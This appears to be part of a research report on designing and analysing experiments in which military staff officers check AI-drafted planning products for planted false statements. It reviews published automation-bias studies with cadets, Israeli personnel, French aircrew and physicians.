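Forty-eight staff officers each review 12 AI-drafted products, such as a movement table and an obstacle plan, for a brigade preparing a defence. Each product contains ten checkable statements, so an officer reads 120 in all. Six of these (5 percent) are false, few enough that officers are unlikely to start expecting errors. Officers have a scenario file and a notice that an AI drafted the products, that the researchers edited them and that they may contain mistakes.

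The planted errors partly imitate ones that a brigade staff found in AI drafts during a real exercise, where they were also planning a defence. According to their account, published by the Modern War Institute, the drafts contained wrong unit designations, phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement) in the wrong order, invented control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

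| Type | False statement | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Phase Line Oak is north of Phase Line Elm | It is south of it |
| Location | The reserve company is at grid 318 604 | It is at 381 604 |
| Logistics | The ammunition convoy needs 45 minutes for 30 km at 20 km/h | It needs 90 minutes |
| Logistics | Nine companies with 120 rolls of wire each need 720 rolls | They need 1,080 |
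| Doctrine | The manual defines a control measure called a "recovery gate" | The manual has no such term |
| Doctrine | The manual requires the reserve to stay 10 km behind the front | The manual has no such rule |

Products 1 to 5 are clean, which gives the tool a good record before it fails. The six products with an error rotate through positions 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the product in position 8 is always clean. Eight officers see each of the six orders, so each error comes first for eight officers and each type of error comes first for 16. All the products describe the situation at the same hour so that they make sense in any order. One weakness is that officers may notice that no product has more than one error.

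Another 24 officers, assigned at random from the same pool, read the same products in the same orders with every error corrected.

### The first error

Eighteen of the 48 officers flag the false statement in product 6, or 37.5 percent. The 95 percent interval comes from a formula that Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.375), n is the number of officers (48) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 25 to 52 percent. It contains every true catch rate for which the observed 37.5 percent would fall within 1.96 standard errors.

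The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar 24 to 51 percent here but fails when p is near 0 or 1. If none of the 16 officers who met a doctrine error first had caught it, that formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, implying certainty, while Wilson's would give 0 to 19 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the familiar interval for small samples for similar reasons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real yes/no data, and Wilson's was one of the two best.

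The study is too small to rank the types of error. Nine of 16 officers catch a logistics error when it comes first, and 4 of 16 catch a doctrine error. The confidence intervals, 33 to 77 percent and 10 to 49 percent, overlap.

In the clean group, 2 of 24 officers flag the true version of the same statement in product 6, so some of the 18 catches probably come from general suspicion. The difference between the groups is 29 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 45 (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals).

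The clean group also shows how checking would have changed without errors. Suppose officers in the main group open an average of 3.1 source documents per product before the first error and 4.4 after it. In the clean group, the average falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over the same products, perhaps because people are tired or have come to trust the tool. The errors then raised checking by about 1.7 documents per product, more than the 1.3 increase in the main group, because checking would otherwise have fallen by 0.4.

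### What 288 responses are worth

Forty-eight officers with six errors each produce 288 responses, and 138 of them (48 percent) are catches. But an officer who catches one error is more likely to catch another, so six responses from one person carry less information than one response each from six people. The standard correction is the design effect, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give as

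design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of responses per person. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, is how strongly responses from the same person correlate. With m = 6 and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 2, and the 288 responses are worth about 144 independent ones. The interval for the 48 percent is then 40 to 56 percent, instead of the 42 to 54 percent that 288 independent responses would give.

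The ICC of 0.2 is a guess. At 0.4, the responses would be equivalent to only 96 independent ones. Planting more errors per officer also has diminishing returns. With an ICC of 0.2, six errors per officer are equivalent to three independent responses, 12 are equivalent to 3.75, and no number is equivalent to more than five.

Researchers can easily overlook the correlation between one person's scores when they assign individuals to groups. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial of diagnostic advice, planned for 25 doctors per group, and its registration lists "No clustering" because the researchers randomised individual doctors. The published version, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 doctors with six cases each. If each doctor's scores correlated at 0.2, the 264 case scores would give only as much information as 132 independent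 scores.

The first-error result avoids this problem because it has only one response per officer, but it can still be affected by clustering within staffs. If the 48 officers come from four brigade staffs of 12, colleagues may have learned the same checking habits. An ICC of just 0.05 within a staff gives a design effect of 1.55, so the 48 officers provide about as much information as 31 independent officers.

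### How many officers a comparison needs

Suppose the brigade now wants to know whether a checklist raises the catch rate for a first error from 30 to 50 percent. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two catch rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates,

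n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93

so the comparison needs about 186 officers. (A simpler formula in Naqvi and colleagues' guide gives 91 per group.)

With 48 officers in each group, the study would have 52 percent power, so it would miss a real 20-point improvement almost half the time. It would have 80 percent power only if the checklist raised the rate from 30 to about 58 percent. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30 to 40 percent, with the same 80 percent power would take 356 officers per group.

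The experimenter should plan around the smallest improvement that would change what the brigade does. Naqvi and colleagues warn that pilot studies are too small for their observed improvement to be used instead. If eight of ten officers in a pilot catch the error with the checklist and three of ten catch it without, the formula gives about 14 officers per group. A main study of that size will probably not detect the improvement if it is really 20 percentage points.

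These formulas don't cover an analysis of all six errors together. For that, the experimenter simulates the study many times with assumed catch rates and counts how often the analysis finds the difference. Jones and colleagues did this with pilot data for their GPT-5 experiment, and so aimed for 50 decision-makers per condition.

### A model with officers and errors

A simple average over the 288 responses ignores that some officers are more careful than others and some errors are harder. A logistic model with separate effects for each handles both:

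log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × first + u(officer) + w(error)

P is the chance that a particular officer catches a particular error. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 when P is 50 percent, positive when P is higher and negative when it is lower. The term "first" is 1 if the error is the first that officer meets and 0 otherwise, so b measures the first-failure effect. Each officer has a value u, and each error has a value w. The model treats both sets of values as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve.

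In the invented data, officers catch 18 of 48 first errors (37.5 percent) and 120 of 240 later ones (50 percent). These rates correspond roughly to a = 0 and b = −0.5. With these values, an average officer has a 38 percent chance of catching an average error when it comes first. That chance rises to 62 percent for a careful officer with u = 1 and falls to 18 percent for a hard error with w = −1. The 12.5-point gap between first and later errors has an interval of about −1 to 26 points, so it could be due to chance.

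The model's weak point is the width of the curve for errors, which it has to estimate from only six errors. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups: five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. In their simulations with two to eight groups, they found it best to start with a model like this one. They advise switching to a separate fixed value for each group only if the software reports a singular fit, typically because it estimates one of the widths as exactly zero. However, they simulated plant heights, and yes/no responses carry less information. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites a simulation in which a logistic model needed at least 50 groups of 50 observations for reliable estimates. The invented study has 48 officers with six responses each, so its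 main result should be the simple 18 of 48, with the model as a supplement.

Six errors also limit how far the results extend. If the experimenter had chosen another six, the average catch rate would have been different, and recruiting more officers does nothing about that. The standard error of the average catch rate, SE, shows how much this matters:

SE² = V(officers)/N + V(errors)/E + V(rest)/R

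N is the number of officers, E is the number of different errors and R is the number of responses. The variance of a yes/no response is at most 0.25. With an ICC of 0.2, differences between officers account for 0.05 of that. Suppose catch rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then V(errors) = 0.0225, and the remaining variance is 0.1775.

| Design | Standard error, in percentage points |
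|---|---|
| 48 officers, the same 6 errors | 7.4 |
| 96 officers, the same 6 errors | 6.8 |
| Unlimited officers, the same 6 errors | 6.1 |
| 48 officers, each meeting 6 errors from a pool of 24 | 5.1 |

For claims about these six errors alone, the V(errors) term drops out and the standard error is about 4 points, which gives the 40 to 56 percent interval above. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same point about statistical power, which is limited by the number of test items even with infinitely many participants. Researchers often ignore this and write as if their results held for all similar items. *The generalizability crisis* argues that this can greatly increase false positives.

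A pool of 24 errors is the best remedy if the team has time to write and check them, and each officer still sees a 5 percent error rate. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) also proposes sampling test materials from a defined population. A team could collect a few hundred mistakes from the tool's past drafts and draw 24 at random, and the results would then extend to that collection. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), a random draw isn't strictly required, because the error term only reflects that the researcher could have chosen other items. But the software will produce an estimate even if the chosen errors don't resemble the rest, and two false locations provide little evidence about false locations in general.

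### What to fix in advance

The experimenter should register these decisions publicly, or at least give a dated copy to someone outside the team, before the first officer takes part.

| Decision | Rule in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Whether the officer flags the false statement in product 6 before handing the product in |
| Sample | 48 officers with errors and 24 without; recruitment stops there whatever the results |
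| Main analysis | The share who flag it, with a Wilson interval; the logistic model is secondary |
| Coding | Two raters who don't know the groups; a vague query does not count as a flag |
| Exclusions | Officers who leave before handing in product 6, or whose log shows another AI tool |
| Suspicious officers | Included in the main result; a second result leaves out the highly suspicious |
| Unplanned errors | Experts recheck every "correct" statement that anyone flagged; real errors leave the false-alarm count |
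| Defective planted errors | Removed for everyone, on the experts' judgement, before they see any catch rates |

An experimenter who decides what to exclude after seeing the data can determine the result, even unintentionally. Jones and colleagues dropped six questions from their GPT-5 experiment because the chatbot had most often conceded on them, which was legitimate because they did it between experiments. It would not be legitimate to drop the "recovery gate" after finding that almost nobody caught it.

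The experiment needs a precise rule for excluding suspicious participants. In *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, a study that deceived participants about a provocation, four raters scored interview answers as not suspicious, potentially suspicious or highly suspicious. A fifth rater broke ties, and the preregistered plan excluded only the highly suspicious participants. Suppose nine of the 48 officers are rated highly suspicious, and seven of those nine caught the first error. Excluding all nine leaves 11 of 39 officers who caught it, or 28 percent, with an interval of 17 to 44 percent.

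Excluding suspicious participants can shrink a sample more than expected. *The Impact of Workplace Health Promotion Programs Emphasizing Individual Responsibility* preregistered their removal from one analysis and lost 69 people, or 27.5 percent. It then added an unregistered analysis that included everyone. Registering both analyses is better. If the checklist study excluded the same share, it would have to recruit 129 officers per group to keep 93.

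The design also needs a rule for unplanned errors in the clean run. If two officers flag a wrong unit name in product 3 that turns out to be the AI's own mistake, the planted error in product 6 is no longer the first failure they have noticed. Excluding them would lose two attentive people, so they should stay in the main result, with a second result reported that leaves them out. If both caught the planted error, the second result is 16 of 46, or 35 percent.

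### With only 20 officers

Many teams will never find 48 officers, let alone 186, and it is hard to substitute other people. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested a British prototype on ten employees of a defence company, none of whom reported military experience. Such a sample is reasonable for finding interface faults, but civilians may respond differently from officers to wrong advice. In a study reported by Defense One (2026), West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken chatbot.

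The simplest compromise is to put all 20 officers in the error group and give up the clean group. If eight catch the first error, the estimate is 40 percent, with an interval of 22 to 61 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether officers usually catch such errors, but it does show that they fall well short of, for example, a 90 percent standard. Without a clean group, the team can't tell how many of the eight flagged the line out of general suspicion.

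Splitting the officers into two groups of ten is usually a mistake. The power to detect a rise from 30 to 50 percent is about 14 percent, and only a rise to almost 90 percent would likely be detected. A null result would therefore not show whether the checklist works.

A team that wants to test the checklist can have every officer work with it on half of the products and without it on the other half, with the order and the errors rotated. Each officer is then compared with themselves, so differences in carefulness cancel out. With three errors in each half, the smallest difference the study has 80 percent power to detect is about

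2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) / (20 × 3)) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percentage points, provided that the checklist helps all officers about equally. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The permitted claim is that the checklist helps officers who may already have seen the tool fail to catch these six errors. It doesn't extend to a first failure. Officers may also keep using the checklist from memory after they put it away, which would hide some of its effect.

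Planting more errors per officer adds little precision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which 27 radiologists each saw 12 wrong suggestions among 50 cases. With 20 officers, an ICC of 0.2 and an overall catch rate of about 50 percent, using 12 errors instead of six narrows the margin of error only from 12 points to 11. A graded score may help more, because it distinguishes a partly right answer from a wrong one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors were enough to detect a difference of 7.6 percentage points in scores between two groups. With graded scores, however, the result describes the quality of the finished work rather than how many officers catch an error.

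Twenty officers are enough to show how errors get through. The researcher watches each officer work and asks about every miss after the last product. If 15 percent of officers have a particular habit, such as checking grids but never unit names, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 20 has it. The team can report that the habit exists and how it leads to a miss, but not how common it is.

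If the officers work together as a staff, each staff counts as one observation. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which two students with AI tools finished a mission analysis three hours sooner than a staff of 14 without them. Because there was only one team on each side, the difference may have had causes other than the tools. With two staffs of ten, researchers could likewise only describe two cases.

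The remaining option is to share the work among colleges. Three colleges with 20 officers each could match the main group of the invented study, and ten could run the checklist comparison, as long as they all use identical products, rules and coding. Each college should split its officers between the checklist group and the group without it. If each college were instead assigned to one group as a whole, an ICC of 0.05 within colleges would raise the number of officers needed from 186 to about 363, which would take 19 colleges.

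## What published experiments did and found

No published military experiment matches the worked design in the previous section. Most test a quick judgement, such as whether an aircraft is friendly, and some have no right answer to score against. Some researchers report that people follow machines too readily, and others that people resist them. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

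### Early experiments on aircraft, targets and hidden soldiers

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task with the help of an aid. The aid gave some participants the aircraft's identity, some a recommendation on whether to fire, and some both. The type of help made little difference when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, participants given only the identity did better than those given a recommendation.

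The same distinction between false facts and wrong recommendations applies to a staff brief. An officer who reads a false grid for the tank company still has to work out where to cross, and may notice in doing so that something doesn't fit, while one who reads "cross at the western site" can skip that step. An experimenter who plants both kinds of error should therefore report them separately.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that the effect of a decision aid's errors depended on how often it made them. The 18 participants decided which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more than wrong information did. When it was right 60 percent of the time, both kinds of error reduced their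 accuracy.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) studied nearly 275 university students, who looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain. The students expressed more confidence in an automated aid than in a human one, but were more likely to disregard the automated aid when they should have used it. They also tended to rely on themselves over either aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice its mistakes more. If so, one planted error could reduce readers' confidence in an AI more than the same error would reduce their confidence in a sergeant. An experiment would need a comparison group with a human source to show this.

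### Three recent military studies

Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 examined whether people in the military rely too much on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares US cadets at West Point with civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with Israeli military personnel. *Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of French student and operational aircrew.

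| | West Point | Israel | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | 2,015 military personnel | 37 students, 37 operational aircrew |
| Possible error | An aircraft wrongly called friendly or enemy | None described | None: both images fit the target |
| Error rate | Half of all recommendations | Undefined | Undefined, but each aid had a stated reliability of 20 to 90 percent |
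| Order | Random, with no clean run | No known errors to order | No known errors to order |
| What participants knew | How far the adviser had been tested | Whether the source was human or AI | The stated reliability of both aids |
| What was scored | Changing a first answer | Approving a strike | Choosing one of two images |

Only the West Point study contains planted errors as this report defines them.

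### Ten aircraft at West Point

The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. Of the 529 invited, 236 completed the survey in May 2025, for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used for the same experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The civilian sample was the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

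Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wing, the shape of its wing tip and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They were then scored on ten aircraft, five easier and then five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

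After each first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions. The participant then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In a ninth condition, the participant received no advice and moved on.

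The design's strengths are that each round has a right answer, participants' first answers show what they thought before the advice, and a human adviser provides a comparison with the AI. In their main analysis, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer from the picture and the guide. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so accepting wrong advice might have been reasonable.

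The error rate is the least realistic part of the experiment. Half of all advice was wrong, and no participant received a run of good advice first, so the experiment can't show how cadets would treat an aid they had come to trust. It also tested only false statements and not omissions, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer.

### What the percentages are percentages of

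The main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). How to interpret these rates depends on which trials the totals include.

The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The same calculation for the 702 civilians gives 1,560 rounds. Both figures are close to the reported totals, so those totals seem to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

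The article describes a narrower set of trials, in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. That set should be about half as large, with about 262 cadet trials and 780 civilian trials. There were two possible answers and the advice was correct on a random half of trials, so it would contradict about half of first answers however skilled the participants were.

If half of the counted trials had wrong advice, the acceptance rates are about twice the reported ones:

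| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials | 7.8% | 18.0% |

The article's regression, which covers only easier rounds with wrong AI advice, supports this reading. The figures to quote for how often people followed wrong advice are its adjusted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The main comparison still holds, because the cadets' rate is less than half the civilians'.

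### The result on algorithm aversion

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 percent of cadet trials (229 cases) and 45.1 percent of civilian trials (718 cases). If the advice was right in about half of the trials, cadets rejected right advice 89 percent of the time and civilians 90 percent. Those rates are hard to believe because participants could check the answer against a picture.

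The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, which likely explains this result. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one seems to have been recorded as rejecting correct advice.

The rejection counts can be roughly corrected by assuming that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. In the cadets' 258 trials with right advice, the advice would then have matched the first answer in about 199. Subtracting those from the 229 trials counted as rejections would leave 30 real rejections, out of 59 trials in which the cadet was wrong and the AI was right. For civilians, the same correction would leave 304 real rejections out of 382 such trials.

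| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, as reported | 44% | 45% |
| Right advice rejected, when the first answer was wrong (estimated) | 51% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed, when the first answer was right (estimated) | 10% | 35% |

On these estimates, cadets were better than civilians at both tasks. Kahn and colleagues instead report that cadets resisted wrong advice better but were just as averse to right advice, and they conclude that reducing one bias may leave the other unchanged. The estimates depend on the assumed accuracy. If civilians' accuracy rose to 65 percent after practice, their rejection rate would be 72 percent, closer to the cadets' but still higher. The researchers could settle this by recounting the trials in which the first answer and the advice differed.

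The same coding affects the results for wrong advice. If a participant wrongly called an aircraft friendly and the AI then made the same mistake, keeping the answer seems to have counted as correctly rejecting the advice. The article also reports that people in both samples rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison is unreliable too, because the count of rejected right advice appears to include all the cases where the participant and the AI agreed.

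### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the cadets' advantage, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes it to training. The experiment did not vary training, and the two samples differ in many other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The cadets also all attended one American academy, and the civilians answered three years earlier, in 2022.

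Skill at the task is a plausible alternative explanation. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so switching to wrong advice is then poor evidence of automation bias. The regression adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, five practice aircraft give only a very rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably leaves much of the difference in skill unaccounted for.

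The case for AI education in particular is even weaker. Cadets scored much higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 against 0.25), but neither this index nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little more relied on them too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The West Point analysis would probably miss such a curve, because it had only 870 trials and used only linear terms for these measures.

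Kahn and colleagues also see good judgement in how cadets treated the adviser's credentials. Cadets switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent from those still in testing, whereas civilians switched about equally often after both. (The article's descriptive table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so these figures are more reliable for comparing conditions than as absolute rates.) The well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other in this experiment, so the cadets' preference, though sensible in general, doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

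The cadets switched at almost the same rate after AI advice (6.5 percent) as after human advice (6.1 percent). This suggests that they did not defer more to AI than to people, though the figures combine right and wrong advice. Comparing wrong AI advice with wrong human advice in the easier rounds only would test automation bias more directly.

Despite these weaknesses, the study weakens the case for the common practice of surveying civilians in place of military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn had defended that practice partly because they saw no reason why people who identify aircraft in the military would differ from civilians on this task. The cadets' acceptance rate was half that of civilians, though the cadets are not yet officers and their rate is based on only 20 acceptances.

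### Approving strikes in Israel

The Israeli experiments appear to contradict any worry about over-reliance. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 personnel, using a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting. It reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

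In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

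None of these accounts mentions a known right answer. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the research project, doesn't mention one either. It says that participants assess target intelligence from AI or human analysts. Whether to approve a strike depends on how someone weighs the military gain against the danger to civilians, and two competent officers with the same facts can disagree about that. A study could still have a right answer to a narrower question, such as whether the person in the building is a combatant, but the accounts describe willingness to strike as the outcome.

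Without ground truth, the experiments can't show whether people relied on the AI too little. Suppose that 60 percent of participants approve a strike proposed by a human analyst and 45 percent approve the same strike proposed by an AI. That 15-point difference would mean the AI group made more mistakes if the target was legitimate and the strike justified, but fewer if the target was a family home that the analyst and the AI both misidentified.

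The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. The experiments compared AI with human sources, so they are good evidence that personnel did not defer more to AI than to humans, but personnel could have deferred too much to both. In the example, 45 percent of the AI group would have approved a strike on a family home.

The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. The abstract describes the evaluations as more thoughtful, but greater willingness to approve a recommendation is an improvement only when the recommendation is sound. In other experiments, described earlier, explanations increased acceptance of right advice without helping people resist wrong advice. A researcher could test whether explanations help people find errors by repeating this experiment with a false detail in half of the target files, such as a vehicle registration that doesn't match the source report.

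In a project described by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made moral decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, and the researchers observed what they did instead of surveying them. The results suggested that people may not always take an AI aid's data into account, contrary to what most researchers assume. This bears on whether people use such data at all, a question that comes before whether they catch errors in it.

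### French aircrew choosing between a soldier and a drone

Marchand and colleagues simulated an attack on ground targets close to friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, participants read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places. One image came from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Participants had five seconds to choose an image.

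The researchers had picked pairs of images that both fitted the description and that people were equally likely to choose, so neither choice was wrong in itself. The stated reliabilities do provide a kind of standard, because someone who took them at face value would always choose the more reliable source.

| Share choosing the soldier's image | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier more reliable | 76% | 89% |
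| Both equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Operational aircrew and students both usually chose the option with the higher reliability figure, and the aircrew did so more consistently. But people chose the less reliable option more often when it was the soldier than when it was the AI. Among operational aircrew, the rates were 28 percent for the soldier and 11 percent for the AI. When the two were equally reliable, the aircrew clearly preferred the soldier (p < .001). The students' preference for the soldier was not statistically significant (p = .07), and neither was the difference between the groups (p = .08).

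Marchand and colleagues had expected the opposite from the operational aircrew, because they read earlier research as showing that older and more experienced people are more prone to automation bias. They cite an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which 40 people at an air base, whose average age was 36, chose an automated aid more often as the risk rose. In Israel, higher stakes went with more aversion to automation. The evidence is divided on whether danger makes military people more or less willing to use automation, and none of these studies shows whether danger makes them better at catching errors.

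The operational aircrew were 29 to 46 years old and the students 20 to 28, so the study can't separate the effects of age and experience. The operational aircrew had also flown real missions of this kind and knew what a soldier on the ground does, while the drone belonged to a future combat system. They may have preferred the more familiar source, and might treat an AI they had used for years differently.

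The researchers conclude that automation bias was absent, which is fair if the term means preferring a machine to a human adviser. In this report, it means following an aid instead of checking it. To check the aid, participants had only five seconds and two images that fitted equally well. An officer who distrusts AI in general may still copy a false fuel total from an AI brief because nobody has offered a human alternative.

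### Errors in diagnostic advice

The military studies above used labels, strike recommendations and images, so the closest evidence on errors in a language model's written advice comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

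Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other 22. Doctors did not have to open the AI's advice, but about 70 percent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

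Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

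These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in the three flawed cases. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they must have scored about 62 percent on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. By the same reasoning, their first choice was correct in about 62 percent of the flawed cases, a drop of 29 points. The effect was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since it couldn't mislead those who didn't. If 70 percent read it in the flawed cases, the drop in correct first choices among them would be about 41 points.

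The drop could come from lacking correct advice, from being given wrong advice, or from both, and only the harm from wrong advice is evidence of automation bias. The trial can't separate the two causes because no group worked without AI. Doctors in the error-free group had correct advice on every case, and some of them presumably needed it. If unaided doctors would score 75 percent, for example, about 10 of the 23 lost points would come from lacking correct advice and 13 from being given wrong advice.

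Neither outcome measures whether a doctor doubted or checked the advice, or noticed that it was wrong. But the scores vary more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7). That would happen if some doctors rejected a false diagnosis and scored well while others based their whole answer on it.

All the doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation, yet they still had a large loss. Without untrained doctors for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course reduced that loss. Training did not vary in the West Point study either, so the value of AI training for catching errors remains largely untested in these populations.

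A follow-up with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a possible remedy and found a difference of 7.6 percentage points between its two groups' diagnostic scores. A headquarters considering a similar prompt for its officers would want to know which cases account for such a difference. Higher scores only in cases with wrong advice would mean that people are catching more errors, whereas an equal rise across all cases would mean that they are working more carefully in general.

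The mammography study mentioned in the previous section, by Dratsch and colleagues, used a different order of errors. The 27 radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to give the system a good name, and the 12 wrong ones were all among the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
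|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of those images. The averages combine the first wrong suggestion with 11 later ones, so they can't show whether the run of correct suggestions beforehand made the first wrong one more likely to mislead.

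Several differences in design could explain why these losses are far greater than those at West Point. The cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. The cadets could match distinct features of the aircraft against a guide, while the radiologists had to use judgement to choose between two categories of mammogram. The cadets also hadn't received a run of good advice that could have led them to trust the AI. Any of these differences may matter more than profession, which an experimenter could test by showing cadets the AI's answer first.

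### No published test on staff planning

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a language model's staff-planning text and recorded whether officers caught them. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing the results.

Several studies from earlier sections each resemble a planted-error experiment on military AI decision support in one respect. The British prototype for analysing courses of action supported a real staff task, but the study was not about planted errors. The DASH experiments did not measure how often an operator caught a tool's mistake. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a language model's text, but not in military work. In the study by Ren and colleagues, loan reviewers checked an applicant's documents rather than an AI's draft.

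The West Point figure of about 8 percent is a poor basis for predicting what share of the false statements in an AI brief officers will accept, because almost everything about that experiment made errors easier to resist. Participants saw one claim at a time, had the evidence in front of them, gave their own answer first and then had to confirm or change it. An officer reading a 50-line brief works under none of these conditions unless the headquarters requires them, and the proof that a line is false may be in a patrol report the officer has not opened.

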